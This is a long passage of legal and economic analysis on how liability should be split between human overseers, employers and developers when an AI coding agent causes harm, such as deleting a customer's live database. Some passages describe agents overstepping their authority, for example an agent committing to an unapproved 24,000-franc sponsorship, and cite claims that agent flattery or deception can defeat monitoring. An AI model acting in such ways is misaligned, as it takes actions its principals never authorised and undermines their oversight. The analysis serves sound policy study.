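The wrong company may hold the duty. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and affects how tired they get. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should therefore be read as giving deployers a matching duty for the causes of bias they control.

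Proof is harder because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows that someone relied too much on a machine rather than making an ordinary mistake. An experiment could test whether a workplace encourages over-reliance, but repeating the original conditions would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could look for signs of inattention in the timing of an overseer's decisions. In the engineer's case, the expert could learn more from all 61 recorded response times than from the last one alone.

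Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this may have trusted the system too much, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one person in such a small group proved nothing. By contrast, deleting a live database by mistake is clearly wrong.

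Providers may respond by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and they would judge measures by whether they work. A warning that doesn't change how the work is done can also shift liability down to the overseer without making anyone safer. The employer could use the memo about dangerous deletions as evidence that it had made its staff aware of the risk, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the engineer consciously ignored that risk.

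Htin argues more broadly that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". This goes too far as a criticism of the AI Act, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, and what Article 14 requires for overseers applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". But it would be right about a national law that punished overseers personally for every danger they missed.

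### Britain's protection for the person in the driver's seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further than the EU in shielding the individual. While an approved car drives itself, the Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", whatever that person knew or failed to notice. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, explains that the company that obtained the approval, called the authorised self-driving entity, is instead responsible for how the vehicle drives.

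The car's signal to take over is called a "transition demand". Once the time for answering it runs out, ordinary driving law applies again, including objective offences such as careless driving. The standard under the Act therefore depends on who is supposed to be driving, and nobody has to decide whether the person was aware of a danger while the car was in control.

The Act can also protect someone who uses a car relying on its authorisation, even if the authorities have since suspended or withdrawn that authorisation. An employer could promise similar protection to staff who use an agent it has removed from its approved list, if they have not yet heard about the removal.

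These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the government was still consulting on the principles for deciding which cars are safe enough to approve. The full consultation document, the Department's *Automated Vehicles*, excludes the safety of handing control back to a person from those principles and leaves it to other rules.

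The Act can excuse the user because an authority will first have tested whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. No authority certifies coding agents like this. A legislator who copied the protection without the approval process would excuse the overseer before anyone had shown that the agent could work safely unsupervised. Approval prompts can also be much more frequent than transition demands, since a driver may face only one demand on a journey and the engineer had already answered sixty prompts.

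### How much directors and managers must know

Company law sets a lower standard for directors than the word "oversight" suggests. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading decision is *In re Caremark* (1996). It concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said directors could fail by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

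The test is hard to meet, but not impossible. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of an ice-cream company after its contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, although ice cream was the company's whole business. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers, who run a company from day to day, have a similar duty within their own areas. A chief technology officer might breach that duty by deliberately ignoring repeated reports of unread approvals, but would not breach it just by choosing a reporting system that turned out to be poor.

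Shareholders bring these claims on behalf of the company, so the customer who lost the database could not use *Caremark* to recover $400,000.

*United States v. Park* (1975) is at the other extreme. John Park was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses after he had received a warning about another. He said he had relied on dependable subordinates. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and did not. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the violation, although he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but this rule, known as the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives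 who said they had not known their eggs carried salmonella.

British financial regulators use a test between these two. Each senior manager at a bank has defined responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the system began in 2016, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

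Under a closely related rule, the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 in 2023. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts properly. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier. He had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who buys an AI agent could well make the same mistake.

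| Test | What the accuser must show | A manager who gave one engineer four agents and never asked how reviews were going |
|---|---|---|
| *Caremark* | The manager knew they were failing to oversee the company or their area | Probably not liable |
| *Park*, if a law applied it to agents | The manager had the authority to prevent the violation and did not | Probably liable |
| UK senior managers | The manager failed to take reasonable steps | Liable if a reasonable manager would have asked |

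The British test suits AI agents best because it covers managers who never ask and gives a defence to those who do. It depends on each firm recording who is responsible for what. Without that record, a company could name the responsible manager after an accident, and might choose the most junior one.

### What a company knows when no employee knows it

Suppose a security specialist at the engineer's company knows that the agent can reach customers' data, a support worker knows that it nearly deleted a database last week, and the engineer knows that nobody reads the prompts. They know enough to stop the accident only if they combine what they know.

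In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals of that size, but the bank had not reported these. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. This rule prevents companies from escaping liability by dividing up their work.

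But adding up what different employees know can make a company guilty when nobody did anything wrong. One employee may innocently make a statement that an employee in another office has reason to think is false. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a 2010 case about a government contractor, another appeals court rejected jury instructions that could turn such scattered, innocent knowledge into knowledge of a false claim. Courts that apply this reasoning would struggle to find that the engineer's company *knew* the deletion would happen.

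A negligence standard avoids most of this difficulty. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court judge a company's conduct as a whole, combining its employees' conduct, even if no single employee was negligent. Failure to provide an adequate system for passing information to the right people can count as evidence of negligence. A court could therefore ask why the support worker's report had not reached the engineer, or whoever set the agent's permissions, without having to pretend that the engineer's company had one mind containing all three facts.

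The question of who should have known also arises between the developer and the employer. A developer may know from testing that its automated check often misses a certain kind of deletion, while each customer sees one accident at most. A reasonable developer would warn its customers in a form that overseers can use. An employer that left such a warning unread would have less reason to blame the developer.

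### California's bar on blaming the AI's autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law does not make defendants automatically liable. The injured person must still prove the ordinary elements of the claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. For example, a developer could argue that the deletion of the database was unforeseeable or that the engineer should have refused, but not that nobody is responsible because the agent chose to delete it.

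AB 316 stops a company from avoiding responsibility by blaming the AI, but the company can still blame the person who clicked "approve", and now has more reason to. The rule works best alongside a clear duty on companies to make that person's job possible.

In Europe, customers may be able to claim without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in products sold from 9 December 2026. It would not help the engineer's customer, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

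### Recklessness for the person, reasonableness for the organisation

These laws suggest using two standards. An overseer would be personally liable only for dangers they knew about or consciously ignored. The employer and developer would be liable if a reasonable organisation in their position would have prevented the harm, even if no one there had thought of it.

The main argument for this division is that organisations can do something about inattention. A person who has stopped noticing danger cannot decide to notice it again, as Alexander and Ferzan argue, but an employer can reduce the number of prompts or keep the agent away from live data. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, similarly finds that failures of human oversight are often outside the overseer's control, and recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how each system involves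 people. The objections to punishing someone for what they did not realise are also weaker when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison.

The two possible standards for individuals are actual awareness and recklessness. Recklessness is better because an overseer who approves a command despite suspecting that it will destroy customer records has made a personal choice that better software would not have prevented.

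German employment law already applies a graded version of this idea to financial liability. Employees who damage their employer's interests at work usually pay nothing if they were slightly careless and share the cost if they were ordinarily negligent. They normally pay the full amount only for gross negligence or intentional harm, and courts can reduce even that if it would ruin them. The employer carries most of the loss because it chose the work and can insure against the risks. This is a little harsher on individuals than the split design, because an employee can be grossly negligent without noticing any danger.

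A law that divides the duty must not accidentally protect the employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the negligence of employees acting in the course of their work, but the victim usually has to show that some employee was at fault. If a new law declared that overseers are never negligent, it might remove the basis for the victim's claim. The law should instead exempt overseers from paying personally for ordinary negligence, leave the employer's liability unchanged, and give the employer a direct duty to organise oversight properly.

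Htin would also make it easier to sue developers. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This would help customers who cannot inspect the system. But it could reward developers for good paperwork, since a developer might follow every step of a standard and still ship a prompt that hides what a command does.

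An obvious objection to the split design is that it lets careless individuals off. Suppose a properly trained engineer with a clear prompt, only one agent to oversee and little else to do approves the deletion of a hospital's records while watching football. The employer has taken every reasonable precaution. Because the engineer never thought about the risk, they may escape liability under a recklessness standard, and the hospital could object that the standard puts the engineer's protection ahead of its loss.

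Personal legal liability is only one consequence. The employer can still discipline the engineer under an objective standard, and a professional body could suspend the engineer's licence if the job required one. The hospital could still claim from the employer, because vicarious liability does not require the employer itself to have been careless. The engineer may also have consciously chosen to stop checking when deciding to watch football, in which case tracing could support a finding of recklessness.

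This does not answer the objection completely. An engineer who simply daydreamed would face only discipline, even if the records were essential to patients' treatment. A legislator who finds that unacceptable could keep liability for gross negligence where someone's life or health is at stake, but only if the overseer had the knowledge, information, control and time to prevent the harm. That exception would cover the daydreaming engineer at the hospital's supplier, but not the engineer with four agents and sixty earlier prompts, unless that engineer was much better placed to prevent the harm than it appears.

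The design also depends on having an organisation to hold responsible. A freelance programmer who runs an agent on a client's server is both deployer and overseer, and chooses the workload, the permissions and the level of checking. A drafter should hold freelancers to the organisation's standard for those choices. Otherwise they could avoid responsibility for a careless set-up by arguing that they were only the person who clicked "approve" when the prompt appeared.

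## What each standard gives an overseer reason to do

A knowledge standard affects how overseers behave long before a court applies it. People who are responsible only for what they knew have a reason not to look for problems, while people who must pay for every loss may refuse safe commands. Legislators therefore have to consider how each standard changes behaviour, as well as whom it would punish.

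### When it pays to find out about a danger

The economist Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked which liability rules lead people to learn about a risk before they decide how careful to be. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain and extend this analysis, which starts with an activity that may be safe or dangerous. The person who runs it knows only the odds but can find out more. That information is valuable because it lets the person pay for precautions only if the activity is dangerous.

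Suppose a company doesn't know whether its agent can reach live customer data. There is a 10% chance that it can, in which case the agent will do $20,000 of damage unless the company spends $3,000 to move it to a separate system. The company could find out for certain with a $500 inspection.

1. Without the inspection, moving the agent costs $3,000, and leaving it where it is causes an average of $2,000 in damage. Leaving it is cheaper.
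2. With the inspection, the company spends $500 and then moves the agent only if it has to, which costs an average of $300. The total is $800.
3. The inspection therefore saves an average of $1,200, and society is better off if the company carries it out.

Whether the company inspects depends on who pays for the damage. Under strict liability the company pays for all of it, so it compares $2,000 with $800 and inspects. It also inspects under what Shavell called a "complete" negligence rule, which treats staying uninformed as negligent even if the company was careful in other ways.

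If a court asks only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, a company that had not inspected acted sensibly by leaving the agent in place, because moving it cost more than the average damage. The company pays nothing if it stays ignorant and an average of $800 if it inspects, so it does not inspect, and its customers bear the loss. An actual awareness standard is even more lenient.

Shavell concluded that strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details. A negligence rule can even make people investigate too much. In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that people who meet the standard of care don't pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so finding out how to meet it can be worth more to them than to society.

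These results assume that nobody has insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make ignorance attractive, because people who discover that their activity is dangerous may face higher costs, and a policy bought before the discovery protects them from those costs. An insurer can correct this with a rebate for customers who find out about the danger and take the right precautions. An employer that promises to pay any penalty imposed on its overseers creates a similar problem, because the penalty then gives the overseers no reason to look for dangers.

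Liability also can't influence people who see no chance of harm, but what they foresee depends partly on the law, according to *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997), a survey of the economic literature. People who may have to pay for unlikely harms have a reason to find out about them. Ben-Shahar would excuse people only for missing risks that would take too much time or money to foresee. That might excuse an overseer who missed a danger buried in a long script, but not one who missed a danger described in a one-page company memo.

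### What it costs to read one prompt

The same reasoning applies to a single approval prompt. Suppose that reading a prompt costs the overseer $1 in time and effort, that one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, and that the overseer pays a penalty of $20,000 for each dangerous approval the standard covers. Over 5,000 prompts, that penalty averages $4 per prompt. An overseer who approves without reading still catches 5% of the dangerous prompts, so their average penalty is $3.80 per prompt.

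| Standard | Cost of approving unread | Cost of reading | Cheaper for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual awareness | $0 | $1.00 | Not reading |
| Recklessness, if the overseer has not learned of the risk | $0 | $1.00 | Not reading |
| Recklessness, if the overseer has learned of the risk | $3.80 | $1.00 | Reading |
| Reasonableness, if reading discharges the duty | $3.80 | $1.00 | Reading |
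| Blame for every bad outcome, if reading catches 50% of dangers | $3.80 | $3.00 | Reading |
| Blame for every bad outcome, if reading catches 15% of dangers | $3.80 | $4.40 | Not reading |

Under an actual-awareness standard, an overseer gains nothing by reading the prompt. One who reads it and sees a danger will refuse the command and pay no penalty, but one who approves it unread pays no penalty either. Under a reasonableness standard, reading costs $1 and removes an expected penalty of $3.80, provided the court accepts that an overseer who read the prompt properly and still missed the danger did enough.

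If blame follows the outcome, the overseer also pays for the dangers they miss while reading. Someone who catches half of them pays $1 for reading and an average of $2 in penalties. Someone who catches 15% pays $1 for reading and an average of $3.40 in penalties, which together exceed the cost of not reading. On these figures, reading is worthwhile for overseers only if they catch more than 30% of dangers. Strict personal liability therefore discourages people who are bad at checking from doing it. How well they check may be partly outside their control, because an agent's flattery or deception can prevent the people who rely on it from monitoring it reliably (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*).

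The 30% threshold is also too high from the customer's point of view. With the $50,000 loss assumed earlier, reading is worth its cost to society if it catches more than 15% of dangers. An overseer who would catch 20% ought to read but has no personal reason to, because the penalty is smaller than the loss. Few engineers could pay the customer's $400,000. Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause, whom he calls "judgment-proof," take too little care as a result.

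The law can also encourage investigation by lowering the penalty for those who investigate. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a firm that can investigate a product before launching it. The firm pays a penalty only if the product causes damage, and the penalty cannot cover the full loss. With no penalty, the firm launches at once without investigating. If the law imposes the maximum penalty regardless of what the firm did beforehand, the firm investigates, but always less than it should. A penalty that falls as the firm gathers stronger evidence of safety can make it investigate more. A rule that overseers fulfill their duty by reading works in a similar way, because those who read pay nothing.

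But such a rule can also make people read prompts when reading does little good. If an overseer catches no more than Anthropic's testers did, reading a prompt isn't worth the effort, but the overseer will still read it to avoid the penalty. Courts and employers should therefore require reading only for prompts where it is likely to help.

If general knowledge of the danger counts as awareness, a recklessness standard rewards overseers for not reading incident reports, because their costs depend on what they have learned. Suppose someone who approves 300 prompts a day is deciding whether to open an incident report. If they leave it closed, they can keep approving prompts without reading them, at no cost. If they open it, they have to spend $300 of effort a day reading prompts or risk much larger penalties.

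This advantage may shrink. Krook expects users' liability to become more relevant as the dangers of AI agents become widely known, and an engineer will then find it harder to claim ignorance. An employer can speed this up by describing each incident at a meeting and recording who attended, but not when a danger appears on only one person's screen.

All these figures assume that every dangerous approval leads to a penalty. If only one in five does, the average penalty for not reading falls to 76 cents, and reading a prompt that costs $1 to read is not worthwhile under any of the standards. The chance of a penalty has to exceed about 26% for reading to be worthwhile. An employer could raise the chance that carelessness is penalized by placing harmless fake dangers among the real prompts, known as seeded tests, instead of waiting for accidents.

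### What accountability does in experiments

Few overseers calculate their expected penalties, and many care more about their job or reputation than about a fine. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people check a machine more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick first measured the problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges as part of a simulated flight task, and some of the students had an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

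In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers used a similar task and told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or their performance on a separate tracking task, and another group was not accountable for anything. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy overlooked fewer events and followed less bad advice. Accountability for speed or tracking did not bring the same benefit, which is a concern for employers that judge overseers by how many prompts they clear in an hour.

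Professionals responded differently. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Warning pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so the warning may have added little. A new legal penalty might also have little effect on engineers who already fear losing their jobs.

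Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this kind of research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- is reasonably well informed
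- has a legitimate reason to ask
- is more interested in how they decided than in how things turned out

People tend to say what their audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they have already done if they learn only after committing themselves that they will be questioned. A trial that begins after a database has been lost does little to avoid these problems. A weekly review in which a senior colleague picks some approvals at random and asks how the overseer reached them could largely avoid them.

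The preference for judging the process fits the rule that an overseer meets the duty by reading, but later evidence complicates that preference. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. The methods group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

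The forecasters had a great advantage over overseers because they regularly found out whether they had been right. An overseer who approves a dangerous command once a month gets very little feedback. Seeded tests could provide more feedback, and holding overseers accountable for results would then make more sense.

Neither the recent experiments on approval prompts nor the court record on false citations settles how well accountability works for people who oversee AI agents. In the experiments, Anthropic and Hossain's team measured what people refused but did not compare people who faced different penalties.

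Some errors may also persist however accountable people are. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failures of human oversight, cites a study of 40 clinicians who used AI to look for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using the AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people follow bad automated advice partly because they don't consider other information and partly because they believe the machine's judgement is better than theirs. A penalty can make an overseer look at the evidence, but it may not convince them to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

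### Refusing everything, checking for show and leaving

An overseer can avoid both reading and penalties by refusing every command. If refusals cost the overseer nothing, this saves the $1 it costs to read each prompt. The employer bears the loss, because the agent gets nothing done.

Uncertainty about what courts will accept pushes people in the same direction. In an example from Shavell's textbook, moderate care is best for society, but courts often misjudge how careful someone was. Moderate care costs 3 units and leaves a 10% chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm. Courts mistake it for carelessness a third of the time, so the person's expected cost is about 6.3 units. High care costs 5 units and leaves a 9% chance of an accident, but courts mistake it for carelessness only 5% of the time, so the person's expected cost is 5.45 units. People therefore choose high care, although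 the extra precautions cost 2 units and prevent only 1 unit of expected harm.

Employers can discourage excessive refusals by setting targets for how much work gets through, but overseers may then be afraid to refuse anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff with such targets be able to override an AI system without harming their careers. That would protect overseers who refuse everything as well as those who refuse honestly. An employer needs to measure how many harmless commands each overseer blocks and how many dangerous ones they miss, and should discuss any unusual pattern with the overseer before penalising a single refusal.

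When staff are scarce, an overseer's caution can also delay other people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) treats each worker's share of liability as a way to influence their behaviour, and accounts for the queues that form when there are too few workers. If one overseer spends ten minutes on every command, other teams may have to wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that such bottlenecks give organisations a reason to reduce oversight. It suggests that software pause only the action that needs approval and anything that depends on it, while the agent continues with the rest.

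A reasonableness standard instead tempts an overseer to do things only because a court will count them as evidence of care. If a court treats a thirty-second pause as proof of reading, an overseer can open the prompt and wait thirty seconds without reading it. In Shavell's medical example, a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart may also order an unnecessary electrocardiogram, because a court can verify the test but may not believe that the doctor listened.

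*The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) explains how this can distort well-meaning people's decisions. In its model, someone decides whether to start a risky project using some information a court could verify and some it could not. If the project causes harm, the court uses the verifiable part to judge whether the person was biased. Fear of punishment leads honest people to give that part too much weight and ignore other useful information. Making the verifiable information more precise can even make decisions worse. An engineer might approve a command because the official checklist shows no problem, despite having good reason to suspect that the agent has been behaving oddly all morning.

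David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine (*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, 2005). Of those who did, 43% said their most recent defensive act involved a scan that the patient did not need. Doctors who resented their insurance premiums had a reason to exaggerate, but records of actual treatment give some support to their reports. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for negligent care (*Defensive Medicine*, 2019). They estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

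An employer can make it harder for overseers to pretend to check by asking for information that only someone who had read the prompt could give. For example, the overseer might have to type the name of the database and say whether a backup exists before approving a deletion. This is worth doing for a few dangerous types of command, but people would soon complete it by habit if it appeared 300 times a day.

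Some overseers will leave the job instead. On the figures above, someone who reads 300 prompts a day and catches half of the dangers would miss one about every 33 working days. If overseers were blamed for the outcome, each miss would cost them $20,000. Nobody who understood those terms would accept them without very high pay. The people most willing to do the work would be those who underestimated the risk or had too little money to pay a penalty, and neither group is likely to be especially careful. In Studdert's survey, 42% of the doctors said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures that often led to complications.

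A reasonableness standard deters people less, because an overseer can meet it by working carefully during paid hours. It would still deter them if courts demanded more than the job allowed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", a concept similar to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

### Near misses and just culture

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. If an engineer approves the deletion of a live database and a colleague restores it from a backup within a minute, the company can learn about the danger while losing almost nothing. But it may never hear about the error if the people involved expect punishment.

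A recklessness standard gives overseers a reason to keep quiet about near misses. If an engineer reports one on Monday and something similar happens on Friday, the report is evidence that the engineer knew about the danger. A reasonableness standard that takes warnings into account has a similar effect. Legislators could reduce the problem by barring prosecutors and employers from using a person's own report to prove what that person knew, though they could still use other evidence.

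Companies face the same temptation. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compare requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks with letting them stay silent. Consumers benefit from disclosure, but firms investigate more when they can keep bad results to themselves. Both effects hold when firms are liable for negligence, but under strict liability the two rules have the same effect. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that strict liability can still distort testing. A seller may test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result, or may secretly test too much so that it can withdraw or fix a harmful product before the public notices.

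Aviation has dealt with this problem by limiting punishment. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Many pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the information. The regulator may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the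 past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

Safety specialists call the wider approach "just culture". A 2014 European Union regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, adapted the idea for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). He would have managers console people who make honest errors, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and punish those who consciously disregard a serious risk. An overseer who clicks through prompts by habit would normally need coaching.

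Denmark's experience suggests that legal protection can increase reporting. In 2001 the Danish parliament allowed air traffic controllers to report errors confidentially and protected those who did from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but it gave the authorities many more errors to learn from.

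Just culture may work less well for people who supervise AI agents than for pilots. Pilots can die in their own crashes, so they have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody will punish them. An engineer who deletes a stranger's data is in no physical danger. Someone also has to decide which errors deserve protection, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that staff will care a great deal about who decides. If the manager who assigned four agents to one engineer makes the decision, the engineer has good reason to doubt the promise of fair treatment.

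Agents have an advantage over aircraft because their software can record every command and approval, which lets an employer find many near misses without waiting for the overseer to report them. But the employer still needs the overseer to say whether they were exhausted, misunderstood the prompt or noticed the danger a second too late, because the records won't show it. Like the American regulator, a company could waive discipline for an inadvertent near miss that someone reports within ten days. The engineer's 61st approval would not qualify, because the customer had already lost the database.

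## Applying the standards to an incident

Once the customer has lost the database, somebody has to decide whether the engineer is accountable. A court, regulator or employer can do this in six steps:

1. Fix the decision at issue.
2. Recover what was on the screen when the person made it.
3. Establish what the person had been told and trained to do.
4. Measure the workload.
5. Apply the knowledge standard.
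6. Look at who set the conditions.

The decision at issue could be the click on the 61st prompt, an earlier choice to stop reading, or the manager's choice to assign four agents to one engineer. Evidence about one of these may prove little about another. An accuser who doesn't specify which decision is at issue can prove that the engineer knew about the memo and then blame them for the click, as if the two were the same.

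Investigators should then rebuild the prompt as it appeared to the engineer, using the same software version and window size, because the log may contain a whole command when the engineer could see only its first line. For the third step, investigators need the training records and every warning the engineer received, not only the one that turned out to matter.

To judge the workload, an investigator needs to know the length of the session as well as the number of prompts. Reading 61 prompts at half a minute each takes about half an hour, which is easy in a three-hour session and impossible in a twenty-minute one.

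The employer's choices come last because they don't settle whether the engineer was also at fault. But an investigation that stops at step five, before reaching those choices, will usually find fault only with the person who clicked.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The same record can be strong evidence under one standard and nearly worthless under another.

| Evidence | Actual awareness | Recklessness | Objective reasonableness |
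|---|---|---|---|
| Short time on screen | Points away from knowledge of the command | Suggests the person did not read, not that they noticed a risk | Strong evidence of carelessness if the command needed longer |
| High approval rate | Almost nothing | May help to show that the person knew they were approving everything | Little, unless some of the approved commands were dangerous |
| Changed settings | The person knew that checks were off, but perhaps not what the agent would do | Strong, if they understood the setting | The person gave up a precaution |
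| Earlier alerts | Knowledge of a general danger at most | Strong, if the person read them and they described this danger | Raise the care expected, even if unread |
| Seeded tests | Nothing about this command | Strong, if the person knew they were failing the tests | What this person and their colleagues can catch |

Time on screen is the easiest of these to misread. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, the engineer could read five or six words in 1.4 seconds, which is enough to recognise a very short command but not to read a long one. The engineer may also have seen the command earlier, in the agent's plan. A long time on screen can mean that the engineer was away from the desk.

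Staff can also learn to wait before clicking, but it is harder to fake the extra time that reading a longer command takes. Someone who is only waiting spends about as long on a one-line command as on a ten-line script.

Long runs of approvals are common, even though they can look like evidence of fault. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of prompts. If each decision were independent, about one user in six would approve sixty prompts in a row. Approving all sixty was also correct if the commands were harmless.

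Settings can mislead an investigator because the person using them may not have chosen them. A colleague may have saved the setting in a shared project file, or it may be the product's default. The investigator should find out who changed the setting, when, and what explanation appeared beside it.

Hindsight can make an alert seem more prominent than it was. After an accident, the memo about deletions is easy to find and looks like a clear warning. But if the company sent forty security notices that month, the engineer had no obvious reason to remember that one.

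Seeded tests come closest to measuring attention directly, but they usually include few dangers. An overseer who catches half of all dangers has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten. Frequent tests also make danger less rare than it is in ordinary work, so the scores probably overstate how much every overseer catches there. The scores are also evidence against the employer if it saw that an overseer caught almost nothing and left them in the job.

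### The log as the main evidence

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts should treat the interaction log as the main evidence in claims for damages. The log is a time-stamped record of instructions, agent outputs, tool calls and approvals. Yao thinks the user's intentions are too hard to prove from loosely worded instructions, and the inner workings of neural networks are too poorly understood to help a court.

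Under this proposal, a court classifies the particular step that caused the harm by asking four questions:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting other people, without confirmation?

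In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but nobody had approved it. Yao compares this user to someone who hires an independent contractor, and would hold the user responsible for the method only if they controlled it or knowingly approved it. If the agent had pursued a new goal of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, and the user would not be liable.

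The proposal also covers people who turn off approval. Yao treats a knowing switch to autonomous mode as a new entry in the log. The switch can increase the user's share of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk, but it would not excuse a design that let the agent do anything afterwards.

Logs work well for finding out what an agent did and who had authorised it, but they are much less useful for assessing the engineer's case. On the fourth question, the agent did get confirmation, at the 61st prompt, but the log entry looks the same whether the engineer studied the command or never saw it. Yao would also ask whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to check, and answering that requires examining the screen and the workload as well as the log.

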